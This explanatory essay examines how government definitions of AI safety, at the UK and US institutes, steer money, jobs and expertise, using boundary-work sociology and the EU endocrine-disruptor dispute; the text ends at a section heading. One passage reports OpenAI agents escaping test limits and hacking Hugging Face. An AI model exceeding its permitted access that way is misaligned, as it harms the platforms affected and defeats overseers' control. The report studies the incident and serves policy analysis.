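# How official definitions of AI safety decide which risks and which experts count

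## What an official definition of AI safety is and what it can change

AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. It began as a research interest, and since 2023 several governments have also set up publicly funded institutes for it. Each government has had to decide which harms its institute should work on, since no institute can test for everything.

Suppose a general-purpose AI model gives someone with little training in biology enough help to make a dangerous pathogen, and a different AI model, which an employer uses to sort job applications, rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group. The UK government's general definition of AI safety, the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, covers both cases (quoted in Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing). The AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in 2023,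 has a narrower focus. Ministers directed it to "the most advanced current AI capabilities" in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023). They listed help with biological and chemical science among the first things to test, along with systemic discrimination, but a hiring product from a small software firm is seldom an advanced system in the sense they meant. The institute would therefore almost certainly test the pathogen model but would probably never examine the hiring model.

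Four institutions come up repeatedly in any account of how governments define AI safety:

- AISI, the UK AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), is a government research organisation that tests advanced AI models.
- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025), evaluates models and drafts voluntary guidance inside NIST, the federal standards agency. By October 2026 it had become CAISSI, the name in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), in line with a wider federal switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence".
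- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that supply general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- The International AI Safety Report is a review of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the group of academics who write it, and it makes no policy recommendations.

The people who study these harms come largely from two research communities. The AI safety community works on keeping advanced systems aligned with human interests, understanding what goes on inside them and testing them for dangerous abilities. Many of its members worry most about catastrophes that future systems might cause. The AI ethics community studies harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, often through fairness measures, accountability and audits. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini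 (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the two subjects overlap, because a language model's training text leads it to write both hate speech and bomb instructions. The term "AI safety" is also ambiguous. It can mean the goal of reducing harm, which both communities share, or the community that goes by the name. An official can have the goal in mind when writing a founding paper and the community in mind when hiring.

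### Mandate, stated definition and working definition

A mandate is the official text in which a government sets out a public body's purpose and the limits of its work. It can be a law, an executive order, a ministerial statement or a policy paper, and is often several of these at once. According to NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the agency's AI work follows from congressional mandates, presidential orders and federal policies, and from needs raised by industry and researchers.

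A mandate also sets an institution's powers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that AISI would not be a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. AISI's definition of safety therefore determines what the government finds out about AI, but affects what companies may do only indirectly.

A harm's exclusion from one body's mandate is poor evidence that the government ignores it, because another part of government may deal with it. In February 2025 the technology secretary told Parliament that bias was not at the centre of AISI's work, but added that his department dealt with the matter "in other places" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Work on an excluded harm does, however, depend on some other body's money and influence.

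An institution's stated definition is what it says "safety" covers. Its working definition is what it treats as safety in its budget, tests, grants and hiring. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar distinction for researchers, using terms from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A group's manifest concept is the one its members believe they apply, and its operative concept is the one that governs how they sort cases. Harding and Kirk-Giannini contend that many AI safety researchers would agree that their field covers all harm from AI, yet treat work on bias or privacy as marginal to it. The stated and working definitions are easier to compare for a public institute, because institutes publish test results and job adverts.

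AISI's working definition of safety looks narrower in emphasis than its stated one, though it isn't confined to weapons and hacking. Its founding paper gave four priorities for testing: abilities that malicious people could misuse, effects on society (psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased outputs, discrimination), the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer effectively constrain a system. The first results it published, which AISI's *Fourth progress report* describes, came from tests in April 2024 on cyberattack, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. None of these tests covered effects on society. One batch of tests is thin evidence, though, and other AISI work has covered such effects. We Count's *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations*, a short summary of an early AISI paper, mentions two case studies, one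 on misuse and one on bias. AISI researchers have since published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, and the 2023 list of effects on society included manipulation and persuasion.

A new official name can also lead readers to underestimate how much of an institution's older work continues. When the US Commerce Department gave CAISI its new name in 2025, it dropped the word "safety" and, according to SSTI's summary, described the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research. Yet the work NIST has published since then includes tests of Chinese models, guidance on responding to incidents during AI training, and a draft method for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system.

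The two definitions diverge partly because of how AI systems are tested. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) distinguishes narrow evaluation, which covers the model and its outputs, from broader evaluation, which covers the model in use and its effects on people. Testers can evaluate the pathogen model narrowly, by questioning it before release and having biologists judge the answers. To find out whether the hiring model discriminates, they need real or realistic applicants, the employer's cut-off score, and some knowledge of what the recruiter does with a low score. A body that relies mainly on pre-release tests will therefore find more harms of the pathogen kind, however broad its stated definition. The British founding paper allowed for this by proposing to study effects on society partly after release, from usage data and incident reports. An institute without regulatory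 powers has to obtain that information from others.

Division of labour is another reason. The same paper reserved for AISI the research that nobody else could or would do, and argued that only governments can run tests that depend on secret national security knowledge. For bias and related harms, the plan was to build on the work of existing organisations, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. An institute that spends little on discrimination may have judged the harm unimportant or decided that others were already dealing with it, and its budget alone cannot show which.

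### How a definition reaches money, jobs and standing

An official definition of AI safety has an effect only when somebody uses it to make a decision. These decisions come roughly in order. The first sets the scope, and budget lines, tests and grant calls then have to fit it. Job descriptions for people who can run those tests come next, followed by panel seats, which go to people in those jobs. The last thing to change is the public's general sense of who knows about AI risk.

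The scope of an official definition affects funding because officials have to justify spending under a heading. The British Budget of autumn 2026 allocated a further £500 million to testing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The office did not say how the money would be divided. A research group that tests chatbots for cyberattack skills fits that heading easily, but a group that audits recruitment software would find it harder to fit.

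Staffing shows most directly how a definition affects which experts count. The 2025 announcement that narrowed the scope of the UK's AISI also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff and tells applicants that they will join senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Such posts lead to roles close to government leaders. Until September 2026 Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Leung then became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In Washington, the administration planned in October 2026 to move three senior officials from the American centre to the White House, according to a report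 by the news site The Information that Reuters relayed.

AISI's standing was clear on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked it to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the risks, and then cited the letter before a committee of MPs. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The process can become circular at this point, since people with standing advise on the next mandate.

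Where a body sits within government can also matter. In July 2026 the government moved AISI into the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The reorganisation also moved the Office for Equality and Opportunity from the Cabinet Office to the housing ministry, and gave responsibility for online safety and disinformation to the culture department. This left expertise on frontier models closer to the Prime Minister than expertise on discrimination. That was probably not the purpose, since the stated aim was to slim down the centre of government and place each function in a department that suited it.

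These cases fit the sequence but don't prove that the definition drove it. Another explanation is that frontier models became more dangerous in 2026, and ministers would have turned to the people who test them whatever the founding paper had said. Separating the two would require knowing whether researchers whose subjects fell outside the definition lost money, posts or seats when it changed, while comparable researchers elsewhere did not. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect such effects to grow as a field's boundaries become fixed in journals, funding bodies and departments. An institute with its own grants programme and recruitment fixes boundaries in the same way, but they argue from the sociology of disciplines and offer no measurements.

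### Four distinctions behind "long-term versus present"

People often describe the dispute over the scope of AI safety as one between long-term and present risks. This description combines four distinctions: when the harm occurs, how severe a single event is, how strong the evidence is, and which kind of system causes it. For every pair of these distinctions, there are actual cases that don't fit the usual picture, in which long-term risks are future, catastrophic, speculative and caused by frontier models, while present harms are current, modest in any one instance, well documented and caused by ordinary software.

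The cyberattack that forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline in late November 2026 shows that a present harm can also be severe, since a single attack affected a whole ministry. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported Burnham as saying that there was evidence AI had assisted the attack, and that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. The attack also shows that a harm can be severe while AI's role in it is still uncertain. Nobody doubted the disruption, but the government inferred AI's part in it from the attack's speed and nature while investigators were still at work.

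Bias can be causing harm now even when the evidence about any particular model is weak. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a critic of the 2025 change to AISI, who cited the International AI Safety Report for the claim that harms from bias, discrimination and loss of privacy are well established. But Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) noted in *Bias in Language Models* that researchers had hardly examined whether the popular bias benchmarks indicate how harm arises in the real world. With pathogens, by contrast, a test can give good evidence of what a model is able to explain before anyone has misused it.

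The UK government's *AI Insights*, guidance updated in March 2026, warns that large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, inherit and amplify the biases in their training data. If the employer's hiring tool runs on such a model, its bias is a present harm from the same kind of system that might later help with a pathogen.

The kind of system does not determine how severe a harm is either. A frontier chatbot that gives one user a slanted answer does a small harm, while a narrow model trained only on genetic sequences might in principle contribute to an epidemic. Measuring severity by the event also misses cumulative harm. A hiring model, for example, may harm thousands of applicants, one rejection at a time.

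The kind of AI system involved does not determine how strong the evidence for a risk is. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, pressed the government about the incident in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). It is a documented event of the loss-of-control type, a risk from frontier systems that is usually treated as speculative. The related forecast, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, is much less secure, and AISI called itself "highly uncertain" about it in its November letter.

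An official definition can follow any of these distinctions or none of them. In its February 2025 letter to Onwurah's committee, the UK government (2025) placed fraud and child sexual abuse inside AISI's remit and bias outside it. All three are present harms, and the government separated them by whether they count as security matters.

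## Boundary-work: how fields and agencies draw the line around expertise

An agency's choice of which harms to cover also affects which experts it has reason to hire. When the UK government put fraud inside AISI's remit and bias outside it, the institute had more reason to hire people who study fraud and less reason to hire people who study bias. Sociologists call drawing such lines boundary-work, which means describing a field in a way that wins it authority, shuts out rivals or keeps outsiders from controlling it.

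Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, took up the old philosophical question of what separates science from other activities. Karl Popper had answered that evidence must be able to refute a scientific theory. Other philosophers and sociologists had given different answers, and studies of working scientists had cast doubt on all of them. Yet people draw the line every day: schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Gieryn therefore studied how scientists describe science when they want something from the public or politicians. They select features, such as its methods or values, and use them to mark other activities as non-science.

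### Scientists describing science

John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured to the public at the Royal Institution in London, wanted more money and more university teaching for science in Victorian Britain. Churches and engineers were both obstacles. Churches had power over education, and when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Many Britons also believed that engineers had produced the steam engine and the telegraph with little help from scientific research.

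Tyndall described science differently against each rival. He called it useful and empirical when he compared it with religion, because scientists checked their theories against observed facts and theologians resented being asked to. He called it theoretical when he compared it with engineering and the practical trades. A brewer, he argued, knew from long experience which conditions made good beer but not why, and so could not explain a spoiled batch. He also played down the usefulness of science in this comparison, likening it to Homer's *Iliad*, which nobody expects to be practical. Gieryn suggests he did this because William Gladstone, Prime Minister for much of the period, often argued that profits would repay industrialists who invested in research. A case for public grants therefore had to rest on something that industrialists would not pay for.

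Tyndall lost the one direct contest that Gieryn describes. From 1866 he advised the Board of Trade on lighting Britain's lighthouses, traditionally the engineers' job. The Board took the engineers' advice, and Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882. Scientists as a group did better. By 1914 public money for civil research had reached £2 million, or 3.6% of all civil spending, and scientists could teach without interference from the churches. Gieryn says only that Tyndall's arguments seem to have helped, and a stronger claim would be hard to support because these gains came in the two decades after Tyndall's death in 1893.

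In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists used boundary-work against phrenologists, who claimed to be fellow scientists. Phrenologists held that each mental faculty had its own organ in the brain, and that bumps on the skull showed how strong each faculty was. George Combe, their leading advocate in the city, had a popular reputation as a scientist until at least 1820. His critics argued that phrenologists put religious ambitions ahead of evidence, made claims too vague to test and appealed to the public over the heads of experts. Combe believed that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. When the philosopher William Hamilton's experiments found the opposite, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one.

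Combe was largely excluded from official science. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. The anatomists kept their reputations and their university positions. Physiological psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as one of them. Outside science, he successfully lobbied for rehabilitation programmes in prisons.

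Gieryn's last case concerns scientists who already had public money and wanted to keep the government from controlling their work. In August 1982 the US Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering conference, because Soviet and East European scientists would be there. That September, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, responded that the government should leave university research unrestricted because it is basic research, which yields knowledge and not recipes for weapons. The panel also argued that American technological leadership depended on this research, and hinted that Washington was underfunding it. To make this case for money, the panel blurred the sharp line between basic and applied science that it had drawn to defend scientists' freedom. Gieryn wrote before the outcome was clear, but by February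 1983 the Reagan administration had begun a high-level review of how to control the publication of sensitive papers.

Gieryn does not accuse any of these people of bad faith. Science really is both practical and theoretical, both pure and applied, so a speaker can honestly choose either description, and professional interest guides the choice. AI safety likewise covers both models that help people develop pathogens and models that unfairly reject job applicants, so an official who stresses one of them may be sincere. Gieryn also expected disciplines and specialities within science to argue with each other in this way, and the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is an example.

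### Regulators and their labels

*Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987) extended the analysis to the officials, companies and campaigners who fought over cancer-causing chemicals in the United States. Regulators had to justify their decisions scientifically, although the science was incomplete and opponents could publicly attack its weaknesses. Jasanoff found that each side separated "science" from "policy" in words that gave people it trusted the right to interpret the evidence.

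The label given to a question can determine who answers it. Suppose rats given large doses of a chemical develop tumours, and a regulator needs to know the danger to people who receive tiny doses. No experiment can settle this directly, so somebody has to choose a mathematical curve that runs from the high doses down to the low ones, and different curves give very different answers. The choice belongs to scientists if it counts as "risk assessment", which means estimating how much harm a substance does, but to officials who answer to politicians if it counts as "risk management", which means deciding what to do. Lynn (1986) traced this division to the writer William Lowrance and found that most of the recent official American reports on cancer risk had adopted it.

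Companies had a practical reason to favour separating science from policy. According to *Boundary Work in Regulatory Controversies*, a summary of Jasanoff's research, industry tended to see the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as a captive of environmental groups. Industry wanted the scientific part of each decision to go to outside reviewers, whom it expected to be more favourable. Others preferred the label "science policy", which the legal scholar Thomas McGarity introduced in 1979 for questions that mix the two. They preferred it because it implied that administrators should decide such questions.

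Everyone accepted the term "peer review", but its meaning could change. Industry used it to mean review by scientists outside the agency. When John Todhunter, a senior EPA official, interpreted the cancer data on formaldehyde in a way that departed from the agency's earlier practice, public interest groups demanded peer review too. They meant review by the agency's own staff, who would probably have overturned him.

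### How a wider definition of harm exposed an agency's experts

Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, describes how the kind of harm the EPA had to deal with changed. President Nixon set up the agency in 1970 to protect the environment "by abating pollution". The White House had in mind damage that people could already see and measure, but laws that Congress passed from 1969 onwards told federal agencies to prevent harm as well as clean it up. The Clean Air Act of 1970 demanded "an ample margin of safety", and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covered chemicals that presented an unreasonable risk of injury. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA did not need certainty before it restricted an industry.

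The EPA's scientists now had to make claims about injuries that nobody had yet suffered, and they relied heavily on animal tests. Pesticide manufacturers took the agency to court, where it had to state each assumption it made in applying animal results to humans. Each assumption gave critics something new to attack, and the agency answered with more detailed rules. It used seven principles for identifying carcinogens in its case against the pesticide DDT in 1972 and seventeen against two other pesticides in 1975. By 1985 the White House science office had a list of thirty-one.

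The EPA also described these principles inconsistently. When the pesticide maker Velsicol asked the agency to submit them to the National Academy of Sciences for review, the agency stressed that they were policy. But in the proceedings against Velsicol's products, it asked the judge to accept them as facts.

The attacks eventually affected how well the agency protected people. The EPA did not accept that any level of exposure to vinyl chloride, an industrial gas, was safe. In 1976 and again in 1985 it tried to avoid defining a safe level by requiring factories to use the best available control technology. Both times the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and the agency had to go back to defining one. Its programme on hazardous air pollutants almost stopped. After the second lawsuit the agency issued only one more standard before 1990, when Congress told it to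 require the most effective achievable technology for 189 listed pollutants.

The EPA's move from visible pollution to possible harm opened its experts to challenge, but how far the challenge went also depended on the law, on politics and on how much money the regulated companies stood to lose. American administrative law made the agency defend its reasoning in open, adversarial hearings, and from 1981 it faced a White House hostile to regulation. The agency also damaged its own reputation. In 1983 a congressional investigation disclosed a "hit list" of scientists whom EPA staff had allegedly considered too pro-environment to serve as advisers. AISI also deals with harms that may never occur, yet its standing rose in 2026. One reason may be that it cannot order companies to do anything, so they have less cause to attack its science.

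The EPA recovered some authority by relying on experts outside its staff. In 1980 it joined the car industry in founding the Health Effects Institute, which both funded but neither controlled. The agency also sent more of its work to its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside specialists. In the late 1980s seventy-five senior EPA staff ranked the risks from thirty-one environmental problems, using scanty data and their own judgement. The next administrator, William Reilly, asked the advisory board to check the ranking. Its committee of forty-five experts reported that values would always influence such rankings, and admitted that the report was more policy-oriented than the board's usual work. Even so, the journal *Science* headed its article on the report "Counting on Science at EPA". The public took the ranking as scientific mainly because independent experts had produced it.

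### Jurisdiction and boundary objects

Boundary-work can fail, but a group that succeeds may gain jurisdiction, a recognised claim to be the one that handles a certain kind of problem. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Abbott argued that professions compete for jurisdiction within a single system, so one profession's gain is often another's loss. New technology can weaken an existing claim or create a problem that no profession has yet claimed. One profession may take over another's work, as psychotherapists did with the clergy, or rivals may reach an agreement, as lawyers and accountants have. A review of the book, also titled *The system of professions*, warns that the theory can indicate where professions will clash but not which one will win.

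A group can hold jurisdiction without doing any boundary-work. Surgeons, for example, seldom have to argue that they should perform operations, because hardly anybody disputes it. By contrast, neither the AI safety community nor the AI ethics community yet has a recognised claim to all the harms of AI, and a government that defines the subject can strengthen either one's claim.

People can also influence how others define a problem without taking responsibility for solving it. Zilberstein (2026), in *Jurisdictional Gerrymandering*, studied people who build AI models for healthcare. They acknowledged that technology could not solve health inequality, yet they kept helping to define the problem, and its existence helped justify their projects. An institute that lists discrimination among its concerns but never tests for it could be in a similar position.

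A boundary object does the opposite of boundary-work, helping groups cooperate without settling their differences. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989 for something flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites" (quoted in *Towards Reference Architectures for Trustworthy Collaborative Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2021). The 2021 paper applies the idea to engineering, where teams from different specialities can work from one architecture document even though each reads it differently.

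Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues that "AI safety" is a boundary object. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) counted discrimination as a safety matter, while California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, concentrated on mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet one standard and fail the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights, job disruption and biological weapons under a title that included the word "safe". Officials with quite different concerns could all support the order, as a boundary object allows.

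Research on AI safety offers some support for this view. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study of safety experiments, co-author networks and job advertisements, concludes that the field's ambiguity is productive because it lets universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange people and resources. However, all of these groups were already working on what they called AI safety, so the finding doesn't settle whether the term also connects them with researchers who study discrimination.

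"AI safety" seems to work as a boundary object in broad policy documents and among institutions that already use the name, but only weakly between the safety and ethics research communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped who writes papers with whom and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. That percentage is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the relative sizes of the two communities. Random pairing would keep half of collaborations within a community if the two were equal in size, and 82% if one had nine-tenths of the researchers. But the study also found that researchers in the two communities were further apart in the network, with fewer paths between them, which points to a real gap.

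Such a gap does not show that the communities are in conflict, because researchers who work peacefully on separate problems would write as few joint papers as researchers who are openly hostile. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's classification of how the two sides deal with each other, in which researchers confront the other side, ignore it, work alongside it on separate problems, or try to build connections. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) asks whether particular funding sources reward confrontation, and leaves the question open.

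### Two objections

Gieryn studied scientists, but ministers and legislators write the mandates of public institutes. They have no laboratory to protect and may not care which discipline gains. Sociologists have shown that people outside science draw the same kinds of line. In *Judgment Under Siege*, Jasanoff (2005) gives the example of President George W. Bush, who treated stem cell research as a question of ethics, not science. In *It's (Not) Just Semantics*, Johnson (2025) analyses how individuals and organisations established "neurotechnology" as a separate subject of transnational law, although existing legal regimes might have covered it.

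Experts can also benefit from how officials frame a problem. *Solving AI ethics?* (2025) used interviews and internal documents to examine an EU process on the ethics of AI in insurance. The way the process was organised let one professional group present itself as able to solve the problem, which strengthened the group's position in the industry.

These replies answer only part of the objection. A minister who narrows an institute's remit may be reacting to a cyberattack, saving money or pleasing an ally. In such cases, boundary-work can describe how the decision affected the experts but can't reliably explain why the minister made it. Showing that a field shaped its own mandate would require evidence of who drafted the text, who advised on it and what they asked for.

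The concept also applies equally to both sides of a dispute. A safety researcher who calls bias a "near-term" issue and an ethics researcher who calls extinction "speculative" both draw lines that favour their own work. Finding boundary-work in either statement doesn't make it false. The Edinburgh anatomists protected their careers when they excluded Combe, but they were also right that bumps on the skull do not reveal character. Even when we know how people drew the line, deciding whether an official definition covers the right risks still requires evidence about those risks and judgements about which matter most.

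### Three signs of boundary-work

An institute may leave a subject out only because of a division of labour, as the British founding paper planned for bias. The cases above suggest three signs that a definition does more than divide labour. These signs combine ideas from Gieryn, Jasanoff and Abbott and are not an established test in sociology.

- The description changes with the audience or the rival. People describe the same field differently depending on whom they need to persuade, as Tyndall did with the churches and the engineers.
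- Resources move. Money, posts or the right to decide pass to the people whom the definition favours, and nobody makes up the loss to those it leaves out.
- Excluded claimants lose standing. Officials, journals or universities stop treating them as competent to speak on the subject, even on the part they know best.

If the line is only a division of labour, the description of the field should stay much the same for every audience, money for the excluded problem should go to the body that took it on, and specialists in that problem should still be heard. Accountants, for example, remained authorities on accounts after they reached an agreement with lawyers.

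The signs fit Gieryn's own cases unevenly.

| Case | Description changed | Resources moved | Excluded side lost standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyndall against the churches | Yes | Yes, over several decades | Partly: churches lost influence over science teaching |
| Tyndall against the engineers | Yes | No: the Board of Trade followed the engineers | No |
| Edinburgh anatomists against phrenologists | Little sign of it among the anatomists | Yes: Combe missed a university chair and phrenologists lost lecture halls | Yes |
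| National Academy of Sciences panel, 1982 | Yes | Unclear by 1983 | No |

The phrenologists are the clearest case of exclusion, but their case shows little of how the description changes from rival to rival, because the anatomists faced only one. Failed boundary-work may leave traces only in what people said. The signs are therefore better for detecting successful boundary-work than for ruling out boundary-work.

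Each sign can also have an innocent explanation. An agency may describe its work differently to a court and to a scientific panel because they ask different questions. Funding may shift because a danger has grown, and a group may lose standing because its claims turned out to be wrong. Timing helps separate these explanations. If funding for a subject falls soon after a new definition leaves it out, while the evidence about the harm has not changed, the definition is a more likely cause than if the evidence had weakened first. The same signs would apply to the dispute between toxicologists and environmental health scientists over endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, and to the renamed AI institutes in London and Washington.

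## Toxicology against environmental health: a dispute over who defines chemical harm

Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that interfere with hormones, which control growth, reproduction and metabolism. Suspected disruptors include bisphenol A, used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans; phthalates, used in vinyl and fragrances; and some pesticides. The European Union needed an official definition before it could regulate them, and two groups of scientists disagreed over what it should be. Many toxicologists wanted to define a disruptor by the harm it does to whole animals at realistic doses. Endocrinologists, who study hormones, and environmental health scientists thought that standard toxicity tests missed much of what these chemicals do, especially before birth.

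### A definition that could take a product off the market

Regulators distinguish hazard, a substance's capacity to cause harm, from risk, which also depends on how likely harm is at the doses people receive. Drain cleaner is hazardous but poses little risk in a locked cupboard. The EU mostly regulates chemicals by risk. Its laws on pesticides and on biocides, such as disinfectants and preservatives, make an exception, which Slama, Bourguignon and colleagues (2016) explain in *Scientific Issues Relevant to Setting Regulatory Criteria to Identify Endocrine-Disrupting Substances*. Once officials identify an ingredient as an endocrine disruptor, they must reject it without first estimating how many people it would harm, apart from a few exemptions, such as for negligible exposure. The same laws treat carcinogens this way. Pesticide and biocide companies opposed the approach.

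The European Commission, the EU's executive, had until 13 December 2013 to adopt scientific criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors. Identification would usually lead to a ban, so this technical definition would determine which products stayed on sale.

In 2002 the World Health Organization (WHO) defined an endocrine disruptor as a substance from outside the body that alters the hormone system and so harms an intact organism, its offspring or a population. An assessor therefore needs evidence of both a change in the hormone system and a harm that follows from it. In 2012 the Endocrine Society, the largest professional body of hormone specialists, proposed a broader definition that covers any chemical that "interferes with any aspect of hormone action". A hormone laboratory could apply that definition without a toxicity study on whole animals. Zoeller, Bergman and colleagues discuss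 it in *A path forward in the debate over health impacts* (2014). Critics of loose definitions asked whether a cup of coffee or a Chinese meal would count, since both change hormone levels. Zoeller and colleagues replied that a meal makes the body release insulin in the normal way, while a disruptor changes how the body responds to the meal.

### Thresholds, curves and potency

Toxicologists usually set a safe dose by giving groups of animals different amounts of a chemical, finding the largest amount that does no visible harm and dividing it by a safety margin, often 100. The method assumes a threshold, a dose below which the chemical does no harm. Toxicologists who defended thresholds for endocrine disruptors argued that the hormone system keeps the body stable, so it can absorb small disturbances. Their opponents pointed out that hormones also direct the development of organs in the womb,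 and that a disturbance at that stage can do permanent harm.

No experiment can settle by itself whether a threshold exists. A study with a limited number of animals will miss very small effects, so a dose that looks harmless may have effects the study cannot detect. People also differ in sensitivity, which blurs any threshold across a population. The EU's own expert group was divided in early 2013. According to Health Care Without Harm Europe's *EU experts unable to agree on EDC thresholds approach*, most members thought thresholds probably existed, though perhaps at very low doses, while others doubted that they existed during development.

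A second disagreement concerned the shape of the dose–response curve, which plots the size of an effect against the dose. Toxicologists generally expect larger doses to have larger effects. If the curve is non-monotonic, meaning that it changes direction, a low dose can have an effect that a high dose lacks or reverses. Researchers have reported, for example, that low and high doses of oestrogen have opposite effects on the developing mouse prostate. If such curves are common, high-dose tests cannot show that low doses are safe.

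Regulators also had to decide whether to exclude chemicals with low potency, meaning those that produce a given effect only in large amounts. But potency depends on which effect one measures. Zoeller and colleagues give the example of lead, which damages a developing brain at doses far below those that kill.

These choices affected whose work would matter. A definition that required proof of harm in whole animals and a minimum potency would have relied mainly on standard toxicity studies. One that covered developmental effects at any dose would have given more weight to hormone specialists, who know which organs are vulnerable and when. Each group's training would probably have led it to its position even if its influence had not been at stake.

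### The editorial of 2013 and the replies

In summer 2013, a group of toxicology journal editors attacked a leaked European Commission draft in an editorial printed in several of their own journals. Dietrich, von Aulock and colleagues (2013), in *Scientifically unfounded precaution drives European Commission's recommendations on EDC regulation*, accused the Commission of "virtually complete ignorance" of their field's established principles. Endocrine disruption, they wrote, is a mechanism that may or may not cause harm, and experiments had proved that such mechanisms have thresholds. They said the Commission assumed that no thresholds existed and planned to regulate any chemical with a hormonal effect in some experimental system. They also objected to a rule in the draft that treated animal results as relevant to humans unless evidence showed otherwise.

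Sources give different numbers of signatories because the published versions differ. The versions in *ALTEX* and *Toxicology Research* list 18 names. The *Toxicon* version adds Frank Barile, for 19, and the *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* version omits James Kehrer, for 17. The 18 editors held posts at 14 journals between them, which matches the usual count of journals that printed the text.

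The editorial followed a letter of 18 June to Anne Glover, chief scientific adviser to the Commission's president. Its signatories, eventually 71, included many current and former members of EU scientific committees. They complained that the Commission had not consulted those committees and had ignored advice from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which had favoured assessing each substance's harm and exposure over drawing up general criteria. The letter was partly about jurisdiction, since the signatories asked for the draft to come back to bodies on which many of them sat.

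Bergman and 40 co-authors replied in August with *Science and policy on endocrine disrupters must not be mixed* (Bergman, Andersson and colleagues, 2013). They objected that the editors had cited no document for their claims about the Commission's plans. The latest public document was a report by 43 experts from 19 member states, industry and campaign groups. It did not assume that thresholds were absent, and it required evidence of harm as well as of a hormonal mechanism. The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different texts, one leaked and one published. But even the leaked draft, as the editors quoted it, required "demonstration of an adverse effect" with a plausible link to a hormonal cause, which counts against the editors on the question of harm.

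The editors had written that nobody can prove the absence of an effect. Bergman and colleagues replied that, in that case, nobody can prove a threshold either, since a threshold is a dose below which effects are absent. The editors had stronger grounds for calling a no-threshold rule unproven than for saying that science had refuted it.

Bergman and colleagues also defended the rule about animal results, because an international framework for chemical safety already used it and the opposite assumption would make animal tests pointless. They were most worried that the editors had presented a political choice as a scientific one. The precautionary principle in EU law lets governments act before the science is certain, and Bergman and colleagues held that politicians should decide how to use that power.

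Grandjean and Ozonoff (2013), the editors of *Environmental Health*, replied in the same month with *Transparency and translation of science in a modern world*. They argued that the toxicologists relied on early twentieth-century methods and neglected genetics and modern endocrinology. They also objected to the demand that regulators study chemicals one at a time. With tens of thousands of untested chemicals and shrinking research budgets, they wrote, most would never be tested under such a rule.

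Both camps described their own position as science and the other's as policy. Elliott and Resnik (2014) argued in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* that neither could separate the two. Someone has to decide how much evidence a government needs before it acts. A demanding standard protects companies from false alarms but leaves people exposed for longer, and a lenient one does the reverse. Bergman and colleagues were therefore also making a value judgement when they called the alternative to their rule on animal results unworkable, even if most readers would agree with them.

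### The conflict-of-interest charges

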